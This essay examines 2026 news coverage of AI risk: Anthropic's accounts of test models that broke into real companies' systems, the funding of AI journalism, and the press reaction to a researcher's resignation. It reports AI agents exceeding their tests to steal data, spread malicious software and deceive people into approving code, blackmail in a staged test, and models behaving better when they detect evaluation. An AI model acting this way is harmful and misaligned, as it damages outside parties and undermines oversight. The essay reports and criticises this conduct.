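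The testers' mistake explains how a model ended up on the internet, but not why it then broke into someone's systems. Anthropic's two accounts of its own incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a long assessment that September, show how much this distinction matters.

| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions found | Three | Four |
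| Material searched | 141,006 test runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Main explanation | Closer to a failure in running the tests than in the models | Models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly |
| Why they carried on | They mostly believed the targets were part of the exercise | In the worst case, the model disregarded strong evidence that its surroundings were real |
| Goals beyond the task | No evidence | No evidence |

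The damage was limited but real. One model took data from a company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security firm's database. A third stopped when it identified its target as real, although reruns suggested that this was partly luck. In a simulated reconstruction of the second case, the same model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack.

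In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' written statements that they were in a simulation. In September it admitted that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Critics usually accuse journalists of assuming that a model has sinister intentions, but Anthropic had assumed innocent ones on equally thin evidence. The company is an interested party in both accounts, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

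Infosecurity Magazine opened its report on the September assessment with the fourth intrusion. The intrusion was new, but the change in explanation was more important because it shifted part of the blame from the people running the tests to the models.

### Whether the models "went rogue"

Glyn Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Techdirt, 2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful way of humanising software that is "great for clickbait headlines" but obscures the important issues. The word suggests that a machine has turned against its makers, but in Anthropic's four cases the models were still trying to complete the exercise they had been given. They were like someone hired to test the locks of one building who breaks into the house next door, which does real harm but is not an act of rebellion against the employer.

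The agents still broke into another organization's systems. The AI Security Institute found "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations", including by an agent that created fake identities to get a person to approve malicious code. Calling these incidents a software glitch would mislead readers at least as badly as "rogue" does. Moody avoids this by listing the incidents in detail and citing METR's finding that about 700 OpenAI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. He also concedes that some of the agents' behaviour is hard to describe without human-sounding words. The second half of his headline is about researchers calling for a slowdown.

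Safety researchers also use "rogue" in a narrower sense. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation, writes of a "rogue deployment", in which agents would secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company. She found the Hugging Face attack far more severe than she had expected, but she treated a rogue deployment as something agents might manage in about six months. When headlines use "rogue" for a badly supervised test, reporters have no separate word for this worse event.

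Describing AI in human terms may not change readers' minds. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave some American volunteers several pages of neutral articles about AI containing phrases such as "how they think", and gave others the same articles with those phrases edited out. A further group read unedited articles warning of catastrophe. Before and after reading, the 815 people in the analysis answered questions on matters such as losing control of AI and who is responsible when it causes harm. The human-sounding language made little or no difference to their views, while the warnings shifted them substantially.

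This weakens the claim that humanising words mislead readers by themselves. But "rogue" both humanises the AI and implies that something dangerous is loose, so it resembles the warnings in the experiment as much as the edited phrases. Hou and colleagues tested readers in a single sitting with long explanatory texts, and they acknowledge that repeated exposure might have an effect. Word choice matters more when people cite these incidents as evidence that AI could cause extinction, as Jacob Coxon did after resigning from Anthropic.

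That November, the news agency AP reported carefully on a series of outages that no AI had directly caused. Over seven days, they hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. AP reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. It also explained an indirect connection to AI, because organisations are hurrying to repair flaws that AI has found, and hurried repairs can break things. But the headline began "Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes", so people who read only the headline might have suspected an attack that the article gave no reason to believe in.

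### Errors that recur, and the opposite ones

Most of the mistakes in this coverage could be put right in a few words.

| Error | As published | Closer to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the test | "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed" (BBC) | AI model tries blackmail in a staged test |
| Assuming an intention | The model "isn't afraid to use it" (Fox Business) | The model often made threats in a fictional scenario |
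| Making provoked behaviour look typical | The lowest blackmail rate was 79% (Nolan) | Rates ran from 0 to 96%, in a test designed to provoke blackmail |
| Giving half the cause | A model hacked a company "due to 'misconfiguration'" (AP) | Testers left a model online, and it hacked a company |

Corrections are harder to get right because they may never reach the people who saw the original story. Some outlets did report the drone correction, including the South China Morning Post in *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator*. Yet Full Fact found the original claim in a tweet that had been shared hundreds of times and in several Facebook posts, and the address of Vice's corrected page still contains the words "goes rogue kills human operator". Outlets were still publishing the Facebook story when Batra complained about it. These examples show how a false claim can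 stay in circulation after its source has withdrawn it, though they don't measure how many people saw each version.

The 2017 story returned in early 2026, when AI agents on a social network called Moltbook appeared to discuss a secret language. Batra told Kahn that the agents had probably been trained on the old coverage of his experiment, which made the new scare "an echo of an echo of an echo". A researcher looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

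Moltbook had serious security flaws, so dismissing it as a stunt would have been just as wrong. The security firm Wiz found that an open database on the site exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million keys that programs use to access online services. Such flaws put people's data at risk whether or not the supposed robot plot was real, and Kahn considered them more important than the plot.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored operation had misused its coding tool for espionage. Some security specialists were sceptical of the company's claims, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure*, which summarises an analysis by the consultancy Thoughtworks. Thoughtworks considered the worries about misuse legitimate despite the commercial narrative around them. Asking Anthropic for more evidence is reasonable, but its interest in looking powerful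 doesn't show that the attack never happened.

Reporters can't always settle such doubts by asking the victims. When Anthropic disclosed its first three intrusions, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. This is partly why the AI Security Institute's report is useful, since the institute has no model to sell and was describing a failure in its own tests.

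## Who pays for reporting on AI

Checking a company's account of what its models did takes time and technical knowledge, and many newsrooms are short of both. The American newspaper chain McClatchy, for example, laid off more than 90 journalists in September 2026 (Owens, *AI slop will not save legacy newspapers*, 2026). Outsiders now cover some of the cost. Donors who worry about AI pay reporters' salaries through a charity, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, while OpenAI gives newsrooms cash, engineers and free use of its products. Many publishers also do business with AI companies or are suing them.

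### The Tarbell Center

Tarbell, founded in 2022, trains journalists to cover AI and then pays them to work in other organisations' newsrooms. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, fellows spend three months on a full-time remote course with guest lectures and graded assignments, then nine months as reporters, with a possible second year. The page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows, and past hosts including CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that Tarbell had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

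Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists $25,993,457 given to the center by 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $23.1 million, or 89%. Jaan Tallinn gave $2.1 million, or 8%, including $807,000 in September 2026. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruist projects, gave $593,334, and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommended a much smaller grant of $10,000 for Tarbell in 2025 because its journalists had impressed him when they interviewed him. He said they had read the research, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than most reporters he had dealt with. His comparison with other reporters is useful evidence, but the grant also raises a different problem, because fellows had interviewed someone who later helped to fund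 their programme.

In October 2026 Tarbell began paying news organisations as well as individual reporters. It pledged to spend $10 million by the end of 2027, as Tani reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026). The first grant was $480,000 for "Machine Gods", a twice-weekly video show that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make in partnership with NPR. Roose covered the 2023 extinction statement for The New York Times. Tarbell gave another $250,000 to NPR's Power and Influence team to report on how AI intersects with politics and money.

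These grants are far larger than Tarbell's earlier ones. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the centre had previously committed about $400,000 over four years, in grants of $1,000 to $20,000. "Machine Gods" alone received more than that total. The $400,000 can't include fellows' salaries, since 16 fellows on the lowest current salary would cost $1.2 million a year. New grants will mostly be between $50,000 and $500,000.

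*Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the subjects that Tarbell wants to support: the leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI incidents, China, jobs, and AI's "transformative potential". Extinction isn't on the list. Someone optimistic about AI could apply under the last heading, though the first three suit people who want AI companies more closely regulated.

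### Donors who own part of an AI company

Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, naming Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, as another investor. The two main sources of Tarbell's money have therefore had a financial interest in a company that Tarbell's fellows cover.

Critics have emphasized this connection. Crozier (2026) investigated it for the Washington Examiner in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, from a partisan newsletter, calls Moskovitz a major Anthropic shareholder and complains that his money pays for both the think tanks that draft AI regulations and "the journalists who cover the whole apparatus". In a social media post, Bass (2026) claimed that Anthropic shares held by Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, had grown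 from $500 million to over $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and argued that the groups it funds cannot afford to let Anthropic fail. Those figures are his own, and a reporter would need to check them against the foundation's filings before repeating them.

Even a much smaller holding would be worth disclosing. But the holding doesn't show that the donors pay for alarming stories to raise the value of their shares. Strict regulation might protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, as the critics say, or it might stop Anthropic from releasing its best models. A wish to protect the investment also would not easily explain why Open Philanthropy is the largest lifetime contributor to MIRI, which wants to stop every company, including Anthropic, from building superintelligence.

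### OpenAI's money

Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026), he puts its cash gifts to US newsrooms at $25 million over the last few years, not counting several large one-off gifts. That is many times what Microsoft or Google has given, and Anthropic had not begun giving by October 2026. Much of the money goes through the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute, two non-profits that support local news. Tofel discloses that both are occasional clients of his.

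Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) and *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), and Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026), give the terms of the main agreements.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Journalism Project | 2023 | $5 million in cash, $5 million in credits | An AI studio, and grants to 31 local news organisations |
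| Lenfest Institute | October 2024 | $10 million, shared with Microsoft | AI engineers for city newsrooms |
| American Journalism Project | July 2026 | $5 million in cash, $3 million in credits, over two years | Grants to more newsrooms, and shared AI products |
| Lenfest Institute | September 2026 | $5 million in cash, $5 million in credits | A second round of AI engineers |

Credits are free use of OpenAI's products, so they cost the company less than their face value and bring it new users. At The Philadelphia Inquirer, one of 11 organisations with a Lenfest engineer, staff recently used AI to process more than 270,000 archive images at about five cents each, or roughly $13,500 in total. The newspaper's technology chief told Nieman Lab, a site that covers the news business, that he would rather spend credits than his own money. Lenfest won't fund a newsroom that plans to use AI mainly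 to replace human reporting and writing.

This money mostly pays for tools and local news, whereas Tarbell pays people to report on AI. OpenAI therefore has less say over which AI stories get written, but many of those stories are about OpenAI. Tofel thinks the company sees the gifts as marketing that may also "blunt any impulses toward regulation or taxation". He still wouldn't refuse them, because turning away some donors implies approval of the rest.

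Grut (2026) argues in *Journalism escapes the AI subsidy trap* that a newsroom isn't truly independent if AI companies pay or subsidise its AI bills, and he expects the cheap terms to end once those companies go public. Technology companies have funded journalism before. Facebook and Google each committed more than $250 million to it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, but Tofel recalls that Facebook later restricted the flow of news to its users.

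In January 2025 OpenAI also agreed to fund four new local Axios newsrooms, in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) called this the first time the company had funded newsrooms directly. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the proposal particularly appealed to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, who had been trying to sway public opinion about AI. Axios says it keeps its editorial independence. The deal hasn't stopped it from publishing prominent warnings about AI, including the list of insiders' p(doom) estimates, but outsiders can't see which stories about OpenAI it decided not to pursue.

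On 2 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN, a daily three-hour talk show about technology with a staff of 11. According to Post Alley's *OpenAI Buys a Media Company* (2026), the show earned about $5 million from advertising the year before and will wind its advertising down. OpenAI promised in an internal memo that the show's editorial direction wouldn't change. But an owner, unlike a grant funder, can replace the hosts or close the show.

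Investors who reject the extinction warning have media operations too. The Nation describes the podcasts and blog of Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen, and the firm's "new media" team, which helps portfolio companies tell their stories.

### Licensing deals and lawsuits

In a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher for the use of its articles. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) is an interview with Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 of them. Early deals often let companies train models on a publisher's archive. Newer deals include training less often, and publishers want payment when a chatbot summarises their work for people who never visit their sites. OpenAI has deals with both The Atlantic and Axios, and Axios disclosed its deal when reporting the renewed grant to the American Journalism Project.

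Other publishers, including The New York Times and eight newspapers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital, are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In June 2026 the Times's publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, told an international congress of news executives that their profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" about abuses by AI companies, according to the Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger*. He is campaigning against companies that his newspaper's reporters cover every day.

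A publisher that licenses its content to an AI company benefits if that company prospers and renews the contract, while one that is suing an AI company gains if the public thinks such companies steal. It is much less clear how either interest would affect coverage of extinction risk. Claims that a chatbot plagiarises help a copyright case, but claims that it will become superintelligent have no obvious effect on one. These conflicts of interest probably matter more for stories about copyright, company finances and product quality.

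A publisher's own conflicts of interest are harder to avoid than those created by a fellowship. An editor can take a Tarbell fellow off a story about the Future of Life Institute, but every reporter at The New York Times works for a company that is suing OpenAI. The practical remedy is a standard disclosure in each relevant story.

### Influence without touching a story

A donor can shape the news by deciding which subject gets a full-time reporter, even without reading a draft. The Washington Examiner pointed out that NBC News took on a Tarbell fellow in September 2025 and announced major layoffs the next month. If a newsroom loses reporters on other subjects while a donor pays for one on AI, the balance of its coverage changes even if every AI story is excellent.

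Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, defends the centre by citing two "firewalls", one that keeps donors out of the centre's work and another that keeps the centre out of its partners' journalism. The centre names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media said that fellows answer to the host newsroom's editors (Tani, 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). Roose, who now has a Tarbell grant, says the centre never interfered when it worked with Newton's newsletter, Platformer.

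No evidence has emerged that Tarbell or its donors ordered, changed or stopped a story. But the firewalls apply only after a fellow arrives at a newsroom. Before then, Tarbell gives applicants a work test, interviews them ahead of the newsrooms, and teaches the fellows for three months. It says it selects people for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". That standard is reasonable, but believers in existential risk and sceptics disagree about what a good understanding of AI includes, and a course designer has to decide how seriously to treat superintelligence.

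The second firewall, which separates Tarbell from newsrooms, also has an exception. Tarbell owns and publishes Transformer, the newsletter that reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book.

Coefficient Giving also funds some journalism directly. In June 2025, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left outlet, for work on policies related to "abundance, progress, and economic growth". The Argument later reviewed the 2025 book favourably. The grant was for other work, but readers of the review have reason to want to know that the outlet and the authors' institute share a funder.

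Sceptics of the extinction warning also have sympathetic funders. The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that supports reporting, gives each of its nine AI Accountability Fellows up to $25,000. The center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accuses technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". Fellows must also write a plan for the effect their findings will have, a more explicit demand than any in Tarbell's published terms. The Pulitzer Center is open about the coverage it wants, and its fellows may do excellent work. But anyone who thinks Tarbell's views taint the journalism it funds has the same reason to doubt the fellows' work.

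Tofel worries less about rich individuals than about companies, because he expects many donors with different motives to balance one another. That may happen as more people make fortunes from AI, but Tarbell now gets 89% of its money from one funder.

### The dispute at NBC

In the autumn of 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had quietly made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the story included the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who was paying the reporter, and NBC quietly added a disclosure.

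OpenAI didn't challenge the accuracy of the reporting in its complaint, and Crosson said it was "telling" that the company had attacked the funding instead of answering the findings. He was right that a conflict of interest doesn't make a story false, but readers should have known about the funding, as OpenAI argued and NBC in effect agreed when it added the note. The institute's $150,000 is only about 0.6% of what Tarbell has received to date. It mattered here because the institute was a party to the dispute, so the size of a donation is a poor guide to when a newsroom should mention it.

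Tani concluded that fellows had produced legitimate scoops, some critical of Anthropic or positive about AI, but that editors might want to "think twice" about reporters whose pay comes from an organisation with a point of view. He disclosed that Semafor, his own employer, had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. A leading expert on ethics in non-profit media declined his request for an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

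A disclosure is useful only if readers can understand it. Tofel advises newsrooms that receive an AI company's money through a non-profit to name both. The same principle applies to Tarbell. Most readers have never heard of it, so "The reporter is a Tarbell fellow" is accurate but uninformative. It would be better to write that the reporter's salary comes from a charity whose main donor also funds groups that warn about AI.

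### What would show influence

The Washington Examiner's review comes closest to testing whether funding affects coverage. The newspaper found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics in articles by the 2025 fellows. But it published no counts and did not compare the fellows with other full-time AI reporters, who would naturally write about regulation too, regardless of who paid them.

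The examples in the review also fit the accusation badly. They include deepfakes, cheating, bigoted models, the electricity that data centres use and chatbots that might encourage eating disorders. Many critics want reporters to cover these kinds of present-day harm instead of extinction. Only one topic, models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is close to the extinction warning. The South China Morning Post's fellow wrote about a company whose researchers had become more efficient with AI, and a few days later about chatbots whose flattery might damage people's mental health.

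A proper test would match each Tarbell fellow with an unfunded AI reporter at the same outlet over the same months. Coders who didn't know which reporters were fellows could then count how often each wrote about extinction or loss of control, whom they quoted, and how many of those sources belonged to organisations that share Tarbell's donors. A difference wouldn't prove that the money caused it, because people who apply for such a fellowship may already find the danger more plausible. Researchers could address this by comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, if Tarbell released its work-test results.

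OpenAI's grants would allow a similar comparison. Lenfest has invited all 11 of its current newsrooms to apply again and expects no more than half to return. Researchers could compare how newsrooms that keep the money and those that lose it cover OpenAI before and after the change, though with so few newsrooms they could detect only a large effect. Nobody appears to have published either comparison.

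Tarbell's money can't explain the wave of alarm that followed ChatGPT, because Tarbell was only about a year old when the extinction statement reached British front pages in May 2023, and it still had only seven fellows in 2024. Any substantial effect would have to appear in coverage since 2025, and none of the large content analyses covers that period.

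## How one researcher's resignation became world news in September 2026

In September 2026, a single story set off disputes about insiders, percentages, hacking incidents and hidden backers, which usually arise from separate stories. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets, but by the next evening his announcement had more than 115 million views, and a senator who agreed with him was promising a bill.

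### The first week

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Pacific time, he published seven posts on X. The technology blogger paddo (2026) quotes the first in *I Agree With Jacob*. In it, Coxon announced that he had resigned after three years of pretraining research at the two companies. He wrote that neither was acting responsibly. He added that the people who make AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

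Coxon gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted anything, according to the Gizmodo article *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon replied on X that Coxon was correct. The Next Web had reported the exchange by 12:33 a.m. California time, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

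On Wednesday afternoon, MPR News published an AP report, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). That evening, Axios published *Scoop*, an interview with Coxon by Mills (2026). Wired and TIME also interviewed him, and somebody created a Wikipedia article about him. On Thursday, Mumbai's Free Press Journal retold the Axios interview in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). The singer Sheryl Crow was alarmed enough to post about him on Instagram.

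Politicians reacted almost as quickly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), a longer version of the AP report, quoted Senator Bernie Sanders as saying that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future. Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He had called for regulation before, and the resignation gave him an occasion to do so again. Pearl described the mood in Congress as a "freakout". *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, from the marketing site ContentGrip, treated the affair as a lesson in how a company can lose control of its own safety story within 48 hours.

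By 13 September the count had reached 169 million views. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building. AP reported that President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" the next day. Coxon gave television interviews to CNN and, toward the end of the affair, to Fox News, where he said Trump "could be a great person to make a deal" with China.

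The audience was probably smaller than some reports claimed. Mills gave the figure as views, while AP wrote that the posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight". X counts a view each time it shows somebody a post, so one person could count more than once. The number of views was still unusually high. According to paddo, it was 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, which implies about six million views for that one. Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, was far more senior and knew far more about the subject of the warning.

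Wired asked Coxon why his statement had spread when so many similar ones had not. He thought it was "basically a question of timing", because AI models had recently broken into real companies' systems. That is plausible, since readers had learned over the summer that AI agents could do real damage. Coxon came from one of the companies responsible, and he described where it might lead in a short sentence. The advance exclusive must also have helped, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the incidents or of X's recommendations.

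### Who agreed with what

Pearl was "gobsmacked" by the size of the reaction to what Gizmodo called "not-at-all breaking news". Hubinger's reply was a stronger news story. He still worked at Anthropic, where he was responsible for work on the problem that worried Coxon. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

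The AP report carried by MPR News didn't mention Hubinger. The longer version in Fortune said that two current Anthropic employees had responded in agreement, but didn't name or quote them. ContentGrip seems right that the colleagues who agreed in public were a bigger problem for Anthropic than the critic who left.

Hubinger did not endorse everything Coxon had written. Coxon had made at least three kinds of claim: a description of what people in the industry believe, a judgement that two companies were behaving irresponsibly, and a forecast that AI systems would "soon be superhuman". Hubinger wrote that Coxon "is correct here" and that he and his colleagues really do believe AI could kill everyone, which confirms the first claim for at least some of Anthropic's staff. On the second, he wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best".

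Stanciuc's summary put Coxon's accusation that the labs are gambling with our lives directly before Hubinger's reply that Coxon was correct. A reader would naturally conclude that Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, thought the company was gambling with lives. Hubinger didn't say that, though his admission that Anthropic had no plan gives the reading some support.

Some details also changed in retelling. paddo's summary says Hubinger put the risk of extinction at over 10% "this decade", but Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. This decade has only about four years left, so the summary makes the forecast much more alarming by putting the same risk into less than half the time.

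AP was more careful than most about the first claim. It reported that "some" people working on AI held the belief, whereas Coxon had written as if they all did. But it said they believed AI could "threaten human life", a phrase that also covers dangers that would kill only a few people. Anyone who read only AP's version missed that Coxon was talking about the death of everybody, which was the reason for the 100 million views.

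### Three years or four months

Fortune wrote its own headline for the AP report, stating that a former Anthropic researcher had quit in alarm at "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab". According to Axios, Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. The article gave three years as his total time at both companies, so the headline contradicted it and would have been correct with "labs" instead of "lab".

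The published reports also differed on his shares and on what he had witnessed.

| Report | Time at Anthropic | Shares | Whether he had seen Anthropic compromise safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPR News (AP), 9 September | Three years at Anthropic and OpenAI together | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Mills (Axios), 9 September | Four months | Left before Anthropic's vested; still holds OpenAI equity | He had not |
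| Pearl (Gizmodo), 10 September | A matter of months, after joining OpenAI in 2023 | Anthropic's had not vested; OpenAI's not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Fortune (AP), 10 September | Three years at "the lab" in the headline, at both companies in the text | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

AP had a reasonable excuse on the first day. It had asked Coxon for comment and got no reply, so it relied on his posts, which gave only the combined total. Fortune has less of an excuse, because it published at 8:52 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday, more than 13 hours after the Axios interview appeared. The AP text still said that Coxon had not responded, though by then he had spoken to at least four other news organisations.

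In four months, a researcher can learn what colleagues believe but can't see how a company's safety rules hold up through several product launches. His time at OpenAI, where he worked on GPT-4o among other projects, gave him more to compare it with. Readers need to know how long he held each job to judge what he could have known, and Pearl was the only one of the four to describe the two jobs in order.

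Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their equity vests, or becomes theirs to keep, and Coxon left two months short of that. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so he may have given up a good deal of money. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That was worth reporting because people often suspect insiders of exaggerating AI's power to enrich themselves.

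However, Coxon still had a stake in OpenAI, which some later coverage omitted. Pearl didn't mention it, and Kanchwala's summary said Coxon had "no financial gain from leaving", which is broader than what he told Axios. It's hard to say how the stake would have influenced him. His shares might rise if his warning made AI look immensely powerful, but they would surely fall if Congress banned superintelligence, as Sanders proposed. He attacked OpenAI as harshly as Anthropic, so greed isn't an obvious explanation for what he did. But readers could have judged his motives for themselves if more reporters had mentioned the stake.

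Nearly everything Axios reported about Coxon's finances also came from Coxon. Mills attributed his four months at Anthropic and the six-month vesting rule to him, but the headline stated without attribution that he "gave up his equity". Business Insider had separately reported that he spent only months at Anthropic. Anthropic could easily have confirmed the vesting rule.

### What Coxon had seen

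The most useful line in the week's coverage came in the second half of the Axios interview, when Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process". He also thought that an excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead.

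This is hard to reconcile with his post, which said that neither company was acting responsibly. He may have meant that trying to build superintelligence is irresponsible however carefully a company does it. Many people who fear AI would agree. But readers would probably take the charge, coming from a man who had just resigned, to mean that the companies had ignored warnings or skipped tests. Mills quoted other lines from the post but not that one, and did not report asking him how it fitted with what he said in the interview.

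Several outlets then wrote as if Coxon were an eyewitness to something terrible. Fortune ran a headline about his alarm at "what he saw", and The Information headed a newsletter *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. Axios ended its interview by counting him among the people who had seen AI's greatest abilities up close and were warning that "what they saw could end humanity as we know it". But Coxon described seeing models that recognise when someone is testing them. The systems he thought might kill everyone did not exist yet, and he wrote in his post that they would come "soon".

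The word "whistleblower", which Axios and the Free Press Journal used in their headlines, gave the same false impression. A whistleblower normally exposes wrongdoing that an employer has hidden. Coxon quit in protest, but he brought no documents and by his own account had no hidden misconduct at Anthropic to expose. AP's headline accurately called him a "researcher". Gizmodo's "Doomlord" and The Information's "Doomsayer" were unfair in the opposite direction, since they made him look ridiculous before people had read what he said. Coxon told TIME he found the word "doomer" "kind of insane", because the heads of the companies had said the same things in public.

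The four reports in the table offered two kinds of evidence beyond what he and colleagues who agreed with him said. The first was the summer's intrusions into real computer systems, which were public and well documented. AP wrongly said that both companies' models had "broken out of testing environments", when only OpenAI's had. The intrusions are good evidence that badly supervised AI agents can do serious damage, but weak evidence about extinction.

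The second was Coxon's remark to Mills that models "know when they're being tested", which he called a daily fact of working with them. A reporter could have supported this with Anthropic's blackmail study of 2025, in which a model behaved much better in the runs where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. That finding is directly relevant to the warning because it suggests that good results in safety tests may not carry over to real use. Axios gave no evidence for the claim beyond Coxon's word, so sceptics could dismiss it.

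None of the four reports quoted a scientist who thought Coxon's forecast was wrong. The longer AP version mentioned unnamed "skeptics" who see company warnings as a way of making products seem all-powerful, but their objection concerns the companies' motives rather than the forecast. A sceptical expert could have briefly explained why hacking a company is a long way from killing everyone, and an expert who agreed with Coxon could have explained why it might not be.

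### The publicist

On 24 September Pirate Wires, an American site that covers technology and politics, reported that Coxon had professional help, although he had insisted that he wasn't working with any third-party organisation. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on the conservative forum Free Republic, copied the site's announcement of the story, which cited "familiar sources" for the claim that the public relations firm DEY. was booking his interviews. The firm represents many of the best-known people in AI safety. One source, said to have direct knowledge, added that it had booked Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

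One of these claims is more serious than the other. Someone who wakes up to interview requests from around the world may well accept a publicist's help, and DEY. could have started after the posts went up. But if the firm booked Soares in advance to coincide with the posts, somebody in the AI safety movement knew about them beforehand and planned around them. This more serious claim rested on a single unnamed source, and the announcement included no reply from Coxon, Soares or DEY.

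The next day Smith (2026) covered the story on the conservative site RedState in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*. "Receipts" is slang for proof, usually documents or screenshots, but the announcement cited people. Others had been suspicious from the start. On 10 September, two weeks before anyone reported a publicist's involvement, Stauffer (2026) pointed out in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, on the site Legal Insurrection, that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. Campaigners and politicians had been pushing for AI regulation for years, so almost any warning would have coincided with it.

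Pirate Wires argued that the public deserved to know who was behind a panic that might shape how such a powerful technology is regulated. It was right, and the same reasoning applies to Pirate Wires. Its founder, Mike Solana, has been an executive at Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that Peter Thiel co-founded. Venture capital firms own parts of technology companies, whose value can depend on how strictly governments regulate them. The announcement also called DEY.'s clients "safetyists", which suggests where the site's sympathies lie. None of this shows that the site's report was false, and the involvement of a publicist doesn't show that Coxon's warning was false either.

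Publicists routinely book interviews for authors, charities and ministers, and nobody considers it scandalous. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own communications staff, and a 27-year-old who criticises both at once could reasonably want help too. It would be odd to hold him to a stricter rule than the companies. Readers could also already tell that the announcement was planned, because Gizmodo had mentioned the Wall Street Journal exclusive two weeks before the Pirate Wires report.

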